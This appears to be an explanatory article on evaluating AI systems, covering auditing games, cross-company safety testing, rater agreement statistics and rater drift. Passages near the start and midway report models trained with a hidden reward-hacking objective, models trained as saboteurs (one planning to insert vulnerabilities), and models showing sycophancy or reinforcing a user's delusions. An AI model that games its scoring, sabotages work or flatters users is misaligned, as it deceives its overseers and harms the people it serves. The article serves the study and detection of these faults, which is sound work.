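In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw, and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the model had a hidden objective to exploit errors in the scoring used to train it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams detected the objective. An operator who relied only on the fourth team would have missed it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and skill is only one possible reason for the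 difference. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the game, tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning, so what an evaluator can inspect also matters.

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can rerun an automated auditor as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single automated investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

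By the detection formula, just four independent investigations, each with a 13% success rate, would have a 43% chance of producing at least one right answer. If "many" means more than four, the investigations probably shared some blind spots, or the right answer was sometimes lost when the findings were combined. Anthropic also used the same game while developing the agents, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

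### Two companies test each other's models

The planted flaws in these games make success easy to measure, but they may not resemble the faults of ordinary models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both tested the models through the API instead of the finished products, and relaxed some external safety filters.

The companies tested for different behaviours. Anthropic's tests focused on sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing and help with harmful requests. In its largest test, an automated auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than they had expected, and that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. They judged o3 and o4-mini to be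 at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI (2025) tested how models handle conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards), hallucinations (made-up facts) and scheming. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. But in one jailbreak scenario, they did as well as o3 once OpenAI checked its automatic grader's work and allowed for the mistakes.

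Tests developed on one system may not reveal the faults of another. OpenAI's testers found some of their conversational attacks while working with particular models and versions, then replayed the same prompts to Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3 on these, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude may have other weaknesses that the prompts didn't test. An operator can have the same problem after an update, when the old prompts test for the previous version's faults.

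The exercise gave OpenAI some new coverage, including tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, but most of the problems Anthropic identified were in areas OpenAI was already working on. Neither company estimated how many faults it would have missed alone. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing such tests involves too many choices for one team to explore them all, and the difference between the two sets of tests supports this.

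### One rater, six languages

A study can depend on a single observer for only some of its claims. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six languages, three times each, and collected 216 replies. A program measured features such as length and formatting. Baluta, a language assessor with twelve years of testing experience, then interpreted a selection of the replies herself. She lists the lack of a second rater as a limitation and notes that official ratings on the language scale she used normally require two assessors.

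| Claim | Evidence | Depends on Baluta's judgement of the replies? |
|---|---|---|
| French replies were about 30% longer than German ones | Averages of 266.4 and 204.9 words | No |
| French replies used lists more often than German ones | 75.0% compared with 63.9% | No |
| Only German replies to a request for emotional support gave a crisis hotline number | The number appears in the saved text | No |
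| The hotline number reflects German "institutional trust" | Her interpretation | Yes |
| Romanian advice on honouring the dead was "culturally neutralised" | Her reading, and the absence of terms for Orthodox customs | Yes, though anyone can search for the terms |
| Romanian creative writing drew on a national literary tradition | Her reading of the imagery | Yes |

The word counts would be the same whoever ran the program, but they depend partly on Baluta, who wrote and translated the prompts. A slightly different French wording might have drawn shorter replies. The counts also don't show that French users received more information, because French may need more words to say the same thing.

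A second reader might also have noticed that Baluta contradicts herself about the Spanish replies to one prompt, "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?", which doesn't explain who "they" were. In her results, she writes that the replies assumed one meaning without saying so and went straight to advice, but in her discussion she writes that they set out several interpretations and asked for clarification. The study's central question was whether equally difficult prompts got equally adequate replies in different languages. She defines a scale for adequacy but reports no ratings on it, so the question remains open.

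Her expertise was still valuable. A program can confirm that the Romanian replies never mention *parastas*, *pomană* or *coliva*, but someone who knows Romanian mourning customs has to think of searching for them.

### When one observer is enough

Keeping one observer has advantages. A change of raters can't distort comparisons between months, and the observer gets to know the system well enough to notice small departures from its usual behaviour. The money saved on a second evaluator can also pay for more prompts, which may help more if the main risk is that nobody has tried the right question.

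In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, one experienced person correctly identified the three saboteurs among five AI models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two harmless ones and run an automated auditor on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models. The automated auditor alone had exposed only one saboteur, because its overall summaries and average scores obscured the evidence in individual conversations. Bowman found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

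Bowman had advantages that many lone observers lack. He didn't know which models were saboteurs, and the automated auditor had already searched widely. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that subtler sabotage would be harder to catch. He still missed some evidence. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, but the audit never included that prompt.

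One observer is usually enough when anyone can check the answer. If the shop's rule is 30 days and the assistant says 14, a second opinion adds little. One person can also prove that a fault exists by saving a single clear example. One rater can be enough to compare two versions if someone mixes the saved replies, hides their dates and has the rater score them all in one sitting, which leaves little time for the rater's standards to drift. The result is still only that rater's view of which version is better.

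A clean report from one observer is weak evidence that an assistant has no fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a certain fault, and that an evaluator would find it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops only to 41%. If five independent evaluators find nothing, it drops to 14%. But if the fault is equally likely to be easy to find (each evaluator has a 55% chance) or hard to find (5%), five clean reports still leave a 28% chance that it exists.

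## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the figures hide?

*Inter-rater agreement* is how far different raters give the same output the same score. If one person scores the same outputs twice, the same calculations give *intra-rater agreement*. Statisticians have devised dozens of coefficients to measure agreement. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), ten Hove and colleagues applied 20 of them to the same datasets and got significantly different results.

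### One set of ratings, several answers

Suppose two of the shop's staff each compare 100 September replies with the March replies to the same questions and mark every reply as changed or unchanged.

| | Rater B: unchanged | Rater B: changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unchanged | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: changed | 4 | 2 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of replies that both raters marked the same, here 92%. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened by chance.

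*Cohen's kappa* is meant to correct for chance agreement. It equals (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater marked 94 replies unchanged and 6 changed. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would have agreed with probability 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. The observed agreement was 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

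*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores among the outputs. Here Dₒ is 0.08 and Dₑ is about 0.113, so alpha is also about 0.29. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains that an alpha of 0 means raters cannot tell the items apart or are in effect drawing scores at random.

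*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Its Pₑ is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where πₖ is the average share of marks in category k. In the example, Pₑ is 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this Pₑ can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

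None of these figures is a mistake. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement comes from a model of how raters would have behaved without any real agreement, not from direct observation. It also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what the researcher is estimating rather than repairing the old estimate.

The kappa of 0.29 hides the staff's agreement on 92 of the 100 replies, and the AC1 of 0.91 hides their disagreement about which replies had changed. Of the ten replies that at least one of them marked as changed, both marked only two. Two people who never read the replies and each marked a random 6% as changed would have an expected kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.87, which makes 0.91 much less impressive. The four counts in the table show all of this, and an operator who publishes them lets readers calculate any coefficient they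 like.

### Which coefficient suits which data

| Coefficient | Formula | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Matching pairs of scores ÷ all pairs | Categories, any number of raters |
| Cohen's kappa | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ from each rater's own shares | Two raters, unordered categories; ordered ones with weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ | Any number of raters, missing scores, categories or numbers |
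| Gwet's AC1 | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ from πₖ(1 − πₖ) | Two or more raters, unordered categories |
| Gwet's AC2 | AC1 with partial credit for near misses | Two or more raters, ordered categories or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between outputs ÷ total variance | Numerical scores |

On a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 2 matters less than one between 1 and 5. AC2 accounts for this by weighting each pair of scores. *PrivDev* (2026) sets out a common choice of weight, which divides the distance between the two scores by the largest possible distance, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. On a five-point scale, scores one step apart get a weight of 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94, and scores at opposite ends get 0. Alpha and weighted kappa can use squared distances too.

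The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) uses variance components. For a single rater it is

ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(residual)],

where V(outputs) is the variance due to real differences between outputs, V(raters) is the variance due to severity, and V(residual) is everything else. For the average score of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k, so averaging raises the ICC even though the raters agree no better than before.

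This version measures *absolute agreement*. A *consistency* version leaves out V(raters), so it ignores differences in severity between raters. If one rater gives three replies 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a gap between them shows a systematic difference between raters.

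### Why a stable system lowers kappa and alpha

Suppose the shop's assistant had changed far more, and the two staff agreed that 46 replies were unchanged and 46 were changed, and again split on eight. Agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.29. Kappa is lower for the more stable assistant because two raters who mark most replies unchanged will often agree by chance.

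If the assistant is even more stable, so that both raters mark the same 96 of 100 replies unchanged and each marks a different two of the other four as changed, agreement rises to 96% while kappa falls to −0.02. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that observed and chance agreement are then so close that a small change in either can swing kappa widely. If one rater gives every reply the same mark, the two are equal and kappa is 0, unless the other rater never varies either. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 from such a case.

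When both raters use the same single mark for every item, kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed in all 14 cases, presumably in place of an undefined result.

Alpha and the ICC have the same weakness. When outputs barely differ, V(outputs) is close to zero, so even tiny errors make up most of the total variance. A drop in kappa from spring to autumn could therefore mean that the raters' judgments have diverged or that the system has become more consistent.

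Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault in kappa that it can be low when the subjects are very alike. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance from all the ratings, as if raters had made all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is always hard to reach with such similar subjects. They take a low kappa as a correct sign that the study gave raters little chance to show they could tell cases apart.

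Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers grouped pairs of their judgements into 384 sessions of 100. They estimated lucky agreement from how often two raters agreed on a wrong answer, and treated the remaining agreement as true reliability. When the mix of answers changed from even to 99% a single answer, true reliability stayed at about 0.55, but average kappa and alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Percentage agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability between sessions, AC1 for 72%, and kappa and alpha for 31% each.

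This is good evidence that kappa and alpha can badly understate how often raters agree for sound reasons. But the researchers' measure of true reliability fully counts agreement on the common answer, while an operator may care mainly about the rare reply that has changed. A session with one such reply in a hundred can show little about whether raters would catch these changes. Judging bars is also much simpler than judging an assistant's advice, and Zhao and colleagues call for replications.

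### Harm ratings of eight models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate the harmfulness of eight models' replies to hostile prompts, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The ratings for four of the models show how far alpha and AC2 can diverge.

| Model | Share of scores that were 1 | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
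| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 0.276 | 0.928 |
| Pixtral Large | 45.1% | 0.620 | 0.784 |

Alpha showed much higher agreement among the raters about Pixtral Large than about Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AC2 showed the reverse.

Low variation partly explains Sonnet 4.5's lower alpha, but GPT-4o had almost the same share of 1s and a very high alpha. The models differed in their scores above 1, where 57% of Sonnet's were 2s, compared with 21% of GPT-4o's. Raters of GPT-4o usually had to tell harmless replies from clearly harmful ones, while raters of Sonnet faced more borderline cases.

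Refusals may also have raised alpha. The three models with the highest alphas were the three that most often gave a stock refusal, which is easy to recognise. Ford and colleagues treated refusals as a separate level when they charted disagreements. If they did the same when they calculated alpha, agreement about refusals would have increased it.

Ford and colleagues attribute Sonnet's high AC2 of 0.962 to raters usually being only one step apart when they disagreed. That is a real form of agreement, but the figure overstates it. With squared-distance weights, scores assigned at random in the same proportions as Sonnet's would still give an AC2 of about 0.88. The disagreements were also mostly between 1 and 2, and the study's *attack success rate* counts any reply with harmful content as a success. A disagreement that barely lowers AC2 can therefore determine whether an attack counts as successful.

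### Fifteen models and a month of escalating delusions

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same script of 30 messages, one for each day, in late 2025. The script did not change in response to the models' replies. The simulated user starts out stressed and worried about online tracking. By day 10 he asks whether people like him are being targeted, and by day 18 he suggests that other people's doubts prove the manipulation works. On day 30 he asks the model whether it is his ally. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day without answering, which left 449 *model-days* (a model-day is one model's reply on one day).

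Four trained psychology students independently scored every reply. The primary scale, *recognition stage*, ran from 1 to 4. At 1, the model treats the worries as ordinary questions about technology; at 2, it mentions wellbeing; at 3, it begins to use clinical terms; and at 4, it has firmly adopted a clinical view. Other scales covered the model's confidence and how often it offered five kinds of response, such as emotional support or psychological interpretation. Sterna and colleagues took the median of the four scores for each day and described four potentially harmful trajectories.

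| Trajectory | Models | Course over the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinical terms and advice to leave the chatbot, both from day 3 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Clinical terms from days 7 and 14, but never advice to step away from the chatbot |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No clinical terms until days 21 to 26 |
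| Delusion co-construction | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Stage 1 throughout, with deepening engagement |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which don't appear in the table, first used clinical terms on days 5 and 6 and first advised the user to step away on day 7. Haiku used clinical terms only two or three days earlier and advised stepping away four days earlier, so calling its response premature depends on a clinical view about how long a model should explore and reassure first. The study also has just one conversation per model, and another run might have gone differently.

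The raters agreed well on recognition stage and less well on everything else.

| Scale | Alpha | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition stage | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.948 |
| Education about technology | 0.617 | 0.621 | 0.868 |
| Recommendations | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.854 |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.807 |
| Emotional support | 0.350 | 0.365 | 0.697 |
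| Confidence | 0.361 | 0.326 | 0.660 |
| Psychoeducation | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.609 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If one rater's ICC is r, the ICC for the mean of k raters is kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With four raters, the ICC for recognition stage is 4 × 0.820 / (1 + 3 × 0.820), or 0.948. For interpretation, the same calculation raises the ICC from a mediocre 0.512 to a good 0.807. The higher figure is appropriate for conclusions based on all four raters, but anyone who repeats the study with one rater should expect something nearer 0.512.

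Sterna and colleagues say they set aside ratings of confidence, emotional support and psychoeducation as too unreliable, but they still compare emotional support between models, with a warning. On days at stage 4, GPT-5.1's two versions averaged 2.45 and 2.71 on the three-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged about 1.1. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, because a generally lenient rater would score every model higher.

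The four models that never left stage 1 had "nominally negative" alphas, although the raters agreed about them more than about any others. If four raters score 30 days and every score is 1 except for two 2s, given by different raters on different days, about 97% of same-day pairs of scores match, yet alpha is −0.01. The 2s are the only variation in the scores, and no other rater gave a 2 on the same day. A reader who saw only the alphas would conclude that the ratings were unreliable for the models whose behaviour was most constant.

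The overall alpha also hides a difference between raters. Rater 1 averaged 2.47 on recognition stage, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was 0.68 to 0.70 between Rater 1 and each of the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Sterna and colleagues call this a *severity offset* and note that medians limit its effect. For example, the scores 2, 2, 2 and 4 have a median of 2 but a mean of 2.5.

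Severity alone may not explain the gap. When scores are spread across the whole scale, a steady difference of a third of a point would lower kappa only slightly, and a rough calculation from the consensus scores puts it near 0.9. Rater 1 probably scored certain days much higher than the other raters did, and rereading those days could show whether he had misunderstood the scale or noticed something they had missed.

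### Agreement is not validity

Raters can agree because they share a mistake. If both of the shop's staff look only at tone, they may agree perfectly that a reply is unchanged even though its returns period has gone from 30 days to 14. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, makes the more limited case for reliability that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions.

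Researchers can also raise agreement by changing what they measure. Students in the delusions study had to flag the first reply that told the user both to stop talking to the chatbot and to seek professional help, and their alpha was only 0.17. Sterna and colleagues then had one adjudicator recode the flagged replies under two new definitions, while a second coder checked a random 43 model-days. The two agreed 95.3% of the time on whether a reply gave any advice to limit or stop using the chatbot (kappa 0.90), and 83.7% of the time on whether it gave any referral to professional help (kappa 0.68). The new definitions are clearer, but they describe something different from the original flag. The agreement shows that two people can apply them, but it is not evidence that such advice protects anyone.

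Evidence that the ratings are valid has to come from something other than agreement between raters. Sterna and colleagues used a program to measure how closely each reply matched that day's message in meaning, compared with messages from other days. The average fell from 0.24 on days at stage 1 to 0.09 on days at stage 4, as one would expect if models stopped following the user's train of thought once they recognised the problem. This supports the recognition scale only modestly, because a reply that contradicts a delusion can use much the same language as one that endorses it.

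Low agreement doesn't always mean poor measurement. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues reject the usual assumption that every text has one correct classification. If a reply is ambiguous, two careful raters may read it differently, and training them until they agree would hide the ambiguity.

### Where the cut-offs come from

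Many studies treat 0.6 or 0.8 as a pass mark. The 0.6 mark matches the labels Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered these labels as a guideline and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. The labels don't transfer to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them for AC1, which can be 0.91 when kappa is 0.29.

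A separate convention treats 0.8 as good reliability and 0.667 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, describe these cut-offs as largely arbitrary too. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest cut-offs at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, according to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*. By these conventions, the reliability of the recognition scores in the delusions study is enough for tentative conclusions when measured by alpha (0.761), good by the ICC for one rater (0.820) and excellent by the ICC for the mean of four raters (0.948).

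Beckler and colleagues propose setting the cut-off for alpha according to the error a particular use can tolerate. Three experts timed 300 events in a video, and their average times served as the reference. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of steady and random error to those times. For each level of alpha, they found the largest error an evaluator might be making, and chose an alpha that kept errors acceptably small. The resulting cut-off was much stricter than 0.8. When they tested newly trained people, everyone scored above 0.9, but one still had a relatively large error and failed.

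The shop could easily make the mistake that such a test guards against. The manager's average was 3.4 and the colleague's was 3.9, on either side of the shop's limit of 3.5. If the manager scored every reply half a point lower than the colleague did, and each person's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater would be about 0.89, well above the usual cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8. The two would still reach opposite decisions about replacing the assistant.

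## How can a change in the system be told apart from a change in the raters?

If the manager handed the monthly scoring over to the colleague, the assistant's average would rise from 3.4 to 3.9 even if its replies stayed the same. A real improvement of half a point would produce the same change in scores. To tell the two apart, the operator has to decide who scores which replies before the scoring begins, and keep old replies so that someone can score them again.

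### The rater equation

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat each score as the sum of three parts:

score = state of the system at time t + severity of the rater + noise

In symbols, the score is y = θₜ + γᵣ + ε. The state θₜ is how good the system is at time t. The severity of rater r is γᵣ, which is negative for a strict rater because strictness lowers the score. The noise ε covers everything else, such as an unusually hard question or a scoring mistake.

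Raters usually divide the work. A *batch* is the set of outputs from one occasion, and its *roster* is the set of raters who scored it, with the share each one scored. If rater r scores a share sᵣₜ of the batch, the batch average is θₜ + Σ sᵣₜγᵣ plus the average noise. The change in the average from batch 1 to batch 2 is therefore

(θ₂ − θ₁) + Σ (sᵣ₂ − sᵣ₁)γᵣ + noise.

The first part is the real change in the system. The sum in the middle is the bias from the roster, and it disappears only if the raters' shares stay the same or their differences happen to cancel. Scoring more outputs reduces the noise but not this bias.

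Suppose the shop hires raters who score replies from 1 to 10. Rater A scores the first month alone, and rater B joins for the second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 7.0 (all replies) | 7.4 (half the replies) |
| Rater B | – | 6.6 (the other half) |
| Raw average | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A's average score rose by 0.4, but the raw average did not change. In month 2, B's scores averaged 0.8 points lower than A's, so if A's severity is set to zero, B's is −0.8. B's share of the scoring rose from zero to half, so the roster bias is ½ × (−0.8) = −0.4, which exactly cancels the improvement. Zhang and Esposito found a similar effect in a company's records, where the arrival of a stricter reviewer partway through hid an improvement in the company's interviewing agent.

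They also warn against using one correction for everything a rater scores. B might be 1.6 points stricter than A about tone but agree with A about accuracy, an average difference of 0.8. Adding 0.4 to both monthly averages would then leave the tone score 0.4 too low and the accuracy score 0.4 too high, and the shop might spend money on fixing the tone.

### Linking raters and batches

The correction worked because A scored both months and both raters scored month 2. An *overlapping design* is a rating plan in which raters share batches and batches share raters. To check a plan, an operator can draw a dot for every rater and every batch, then draw a line between a rater and a batch if the rater scored any part of it. If the lines join all the dots into one network, the plan is *connected*, and the operator can compare any two batches.

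The link can be indirect. If B scores month 3 alone and gives it an average of 6.9, B's average has risen by 0.3 since month 2. Month 3 would then score 7.7 on A's scale, although A never saw it. Economists use the same reasoning to separate the effects of workers and employers on pay, by following people who change jobs. A regression with one term for each batch and one for each rater can do this calculation for many raters and months at once.

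Suppose A had left after month 1 and B had scored all of month 2, averaging 6.6. The assistant may have declined by 0.4 while B is as strict as A, or improved by 0.4 while B is 0.8 points stricter. Any other combination that adds up to −0.4 fits just as well. The plan isn't connected, so more scores from B would not help.

Long chains are also less precise than direct links. If each comparison between neighbouring months has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors are independent, a comparison across three links has a standard error of about 0.17. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend keeping at least one rater on every batch and giving a fraction of every batch to two raters. They count a new version of a judge model as a new rater.

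A connected plan removes the roster bias on two conditions. One is that nobody assigns the harder replies to a particular rater. If B's half of month 2 had been harder by 0.3 points, B would really be only 0.5 points stricter than A. A's 7.4 would come from the easier half and overstate the batch by 0.15, so the real improvement would be 0.25 instead of 0.4. Assigning replies at random prevents this, apart from chance differences.

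The other condition is that each rater's severity stays constant. Overlap provides a partial check, because raters who share several batches should differ by about the same amount in each. If the gap between A and B shrank from 0.8 in month 2 to 0.5 in month 4, either at least one of them changed or the difference is due to chance. If a rater did change, their scores wouldn't show which one. The scores also wouldn't show who was right to begin with, since the method estimates only differences between raters.

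### Scores in ordered categories

The rater equation treats every point on the scale as worth the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, though, raters may move easily from 2 to 3 and very reluctantly from 4 to 5, and a lenient rater can't give more than 5. The *many-facet Rasch model* avoids this by predicting how likely a rater is to choose one category over the one below it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the formula as

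log [p(k) / p(k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ,

where p(k) is the probability that rater j gives output n a score of k on item i, such as tone or accuracy. The other terms are:

- θₙ, the quality being measured in output n
- δᵢ, the difficulty of scoring well on item i
- αⱼ, the severity of rater j, which is positive here for a strict rater because the formula subtracts it
- τₖ, the threshold between category k − 1 and category k

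All four are in *logits*, the unit of log-odds. Suppose θₙ − δᵢ − τₖ is 1 for the step from 3 to 4. When a rater with severity 0 chooses between those two scores, the odds of a 4 are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. For a rater with severity 1, the odds are even, so the same reply has a 50% probability of a 4.

Like the simpler equation, the model needs connected ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. Nobody could read them all, but 70 of the comments had more than 200 sets of ratings each, and these formed the basis of the measurement scale. To compare language models with the human raters, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from people. The new ratings could then affect only the estimates of each language model's severity and of the category thresholds.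 An operator can do the same over time by fixing the scores of some saved outputs and re-estimating each rater's severity every few months.

### When the raters drift together

*Rater drift* is a change over time in the standard a rater applies. Suppose rater A rescores the month 1 replies in month 2, without knowing which month they came from, and they now average 7.2 instead of 7.0. The replies haven't changed, so A has become 0.2 points more lenient. By A's current standard, the assistant went from 7.2 to 7.4, so half of the 0.4-point rise from 7.0 to 7.4 was rater drift.

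More overlap would not have revealed this if the other raters had drifted too. If B had scored both months and also become 0.2 points more lenient, the gap between the two raters would have stayed at 0.8 and both would have reported a rise of 0.4. In the rater equation, an operator can add 0.2 to every rater's severity in month 2 and subtract 0.2 from the system's state without changing any score, so no analysis of the scores alone can determine which version is true. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that their reviewers' shared standard did not change.

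Raters can drift even after careful training. In *Good role models?*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, every examiner had to match earlier coding with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.9 before starting, and all of them did. Other examiners later coded ten randomly chosen videos independently, which showed that the examiner responsible for brushing movements had drifted.

Observers may also take more care when they know someone is checking. *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a study of teachers, had a second observer code at least 30% of the sessions. The researchers chose these sessions at random, didn't tell the main observer which they were, and kept both observers unaware of the study phase.

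A second observer can miss drift that both observers share. In *Student, instructor, and observer agreement regarding frequencies of scientific teaching practices*, two observers coded ten courses together at the end of the project and reached an average match score of 0.94. This is good evidence that they still agreed with each other, but it doesn't show that they still applied their original standard. They had trained by discussing disagreements until they reached consensus, which could also shift the whole group's standard. Recoding some of the earliest videos would have tested whether their standard had changed.

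### Rescoring old outputs

*Anchor outputs* are stored outputs that raters score again later to reveal drift. Testing organisations do something similar with essays and other written answers. When they reuse a question, they need to check whether the current raters have drifted from the original scoring, so they have those raters score old answers (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*). The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a related practice of mixing answers that experts have already scored into each rater's normal work. If a rater's scores stray too far from the experts', the organisation can retrain the rater, rescore their work or dismiss the rater.

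For the shop's assistant, the procedure could look like this:

1. In the first month, save a random sample of scored replies, along with the questions and anything else the raters saw.
2. In a later month, remove dates and version names and mix the saved replies with new ones.
3. Have the original raters score the mixture in random order.
4. Subtract the old average for the saved replies from their new average to estimate the drift, then subtract the drift from the apparent change in the system.

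If the original raters have left, new raters can score the mixture instead. The difference in scores on the saved replies then reflects both drift and any difference in severity between the two groups, but subtracting it still corrects the comparison between months.

The correction is an estimate with its own error. If the difference between a rater's two scores for the same reply has a standard deviation of one point, 25 anchors give a standard error of 0.2, as large as A's drift in the example. The anchors should also resemble the new replies, because a rater may become stricter about long answers and not about short ones. Blinding can also fail, because an old reply may mention last winter's sale or have a style that raters recognise.

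Choosing anchors by their old scores can make raters seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose 90% of the assistant's replies are good, and raters pass or fail each one but make a mistake 10% of the time. They will pass 82% of the replies and fail 18%. Half of the failures will be good replies failed by mistake. Now the shop picks 50 passes and 50 failures as anchors, to have plenty of both, and the raters score them again by the same standard. They pass about half of the old failures and 89% of the old passes. The overall pass rate among the anchors rises from 50% to about 70%, so the raters seem to have become much more lenient. With anchors in the original proportions, 82 passes and 18 failures, the expected pass rate stays at 82%.

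In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated this problem under 78,750 combinations of conditions. When they chose equal numbers of answers from each score level and compared old with new scores in the usual way, they got far too many false alarms. Choosing answers in proportion to how often each score occurred kept false alarms under control. But a proportional sample may contain very few answers with rare scores, which can be the ones an operator cares about most.

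Their alternative requires a second score for some answers on the first occasion. The analyst takes all the answers that first received a particular score and compares the later scores with those second scores. In the shop's case, a second rater in the first month would also have passed about half of the failed replies, so the later result would be expected. On average, this method raised a false alarm in only 1 to 2% of simulations without drift, however Donoghue and Sgammato selected the answers. It was worse at detecting small changes when there were only 50 answers.

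Rater drift isn't always large enough to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. has an interest in showing that scoring is stable. A student's result also combines several scores, so errors in different directions can offset one another. An operator who follows a single rating of tone over six months has less protection from drift.

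### How often people repeat their own scores

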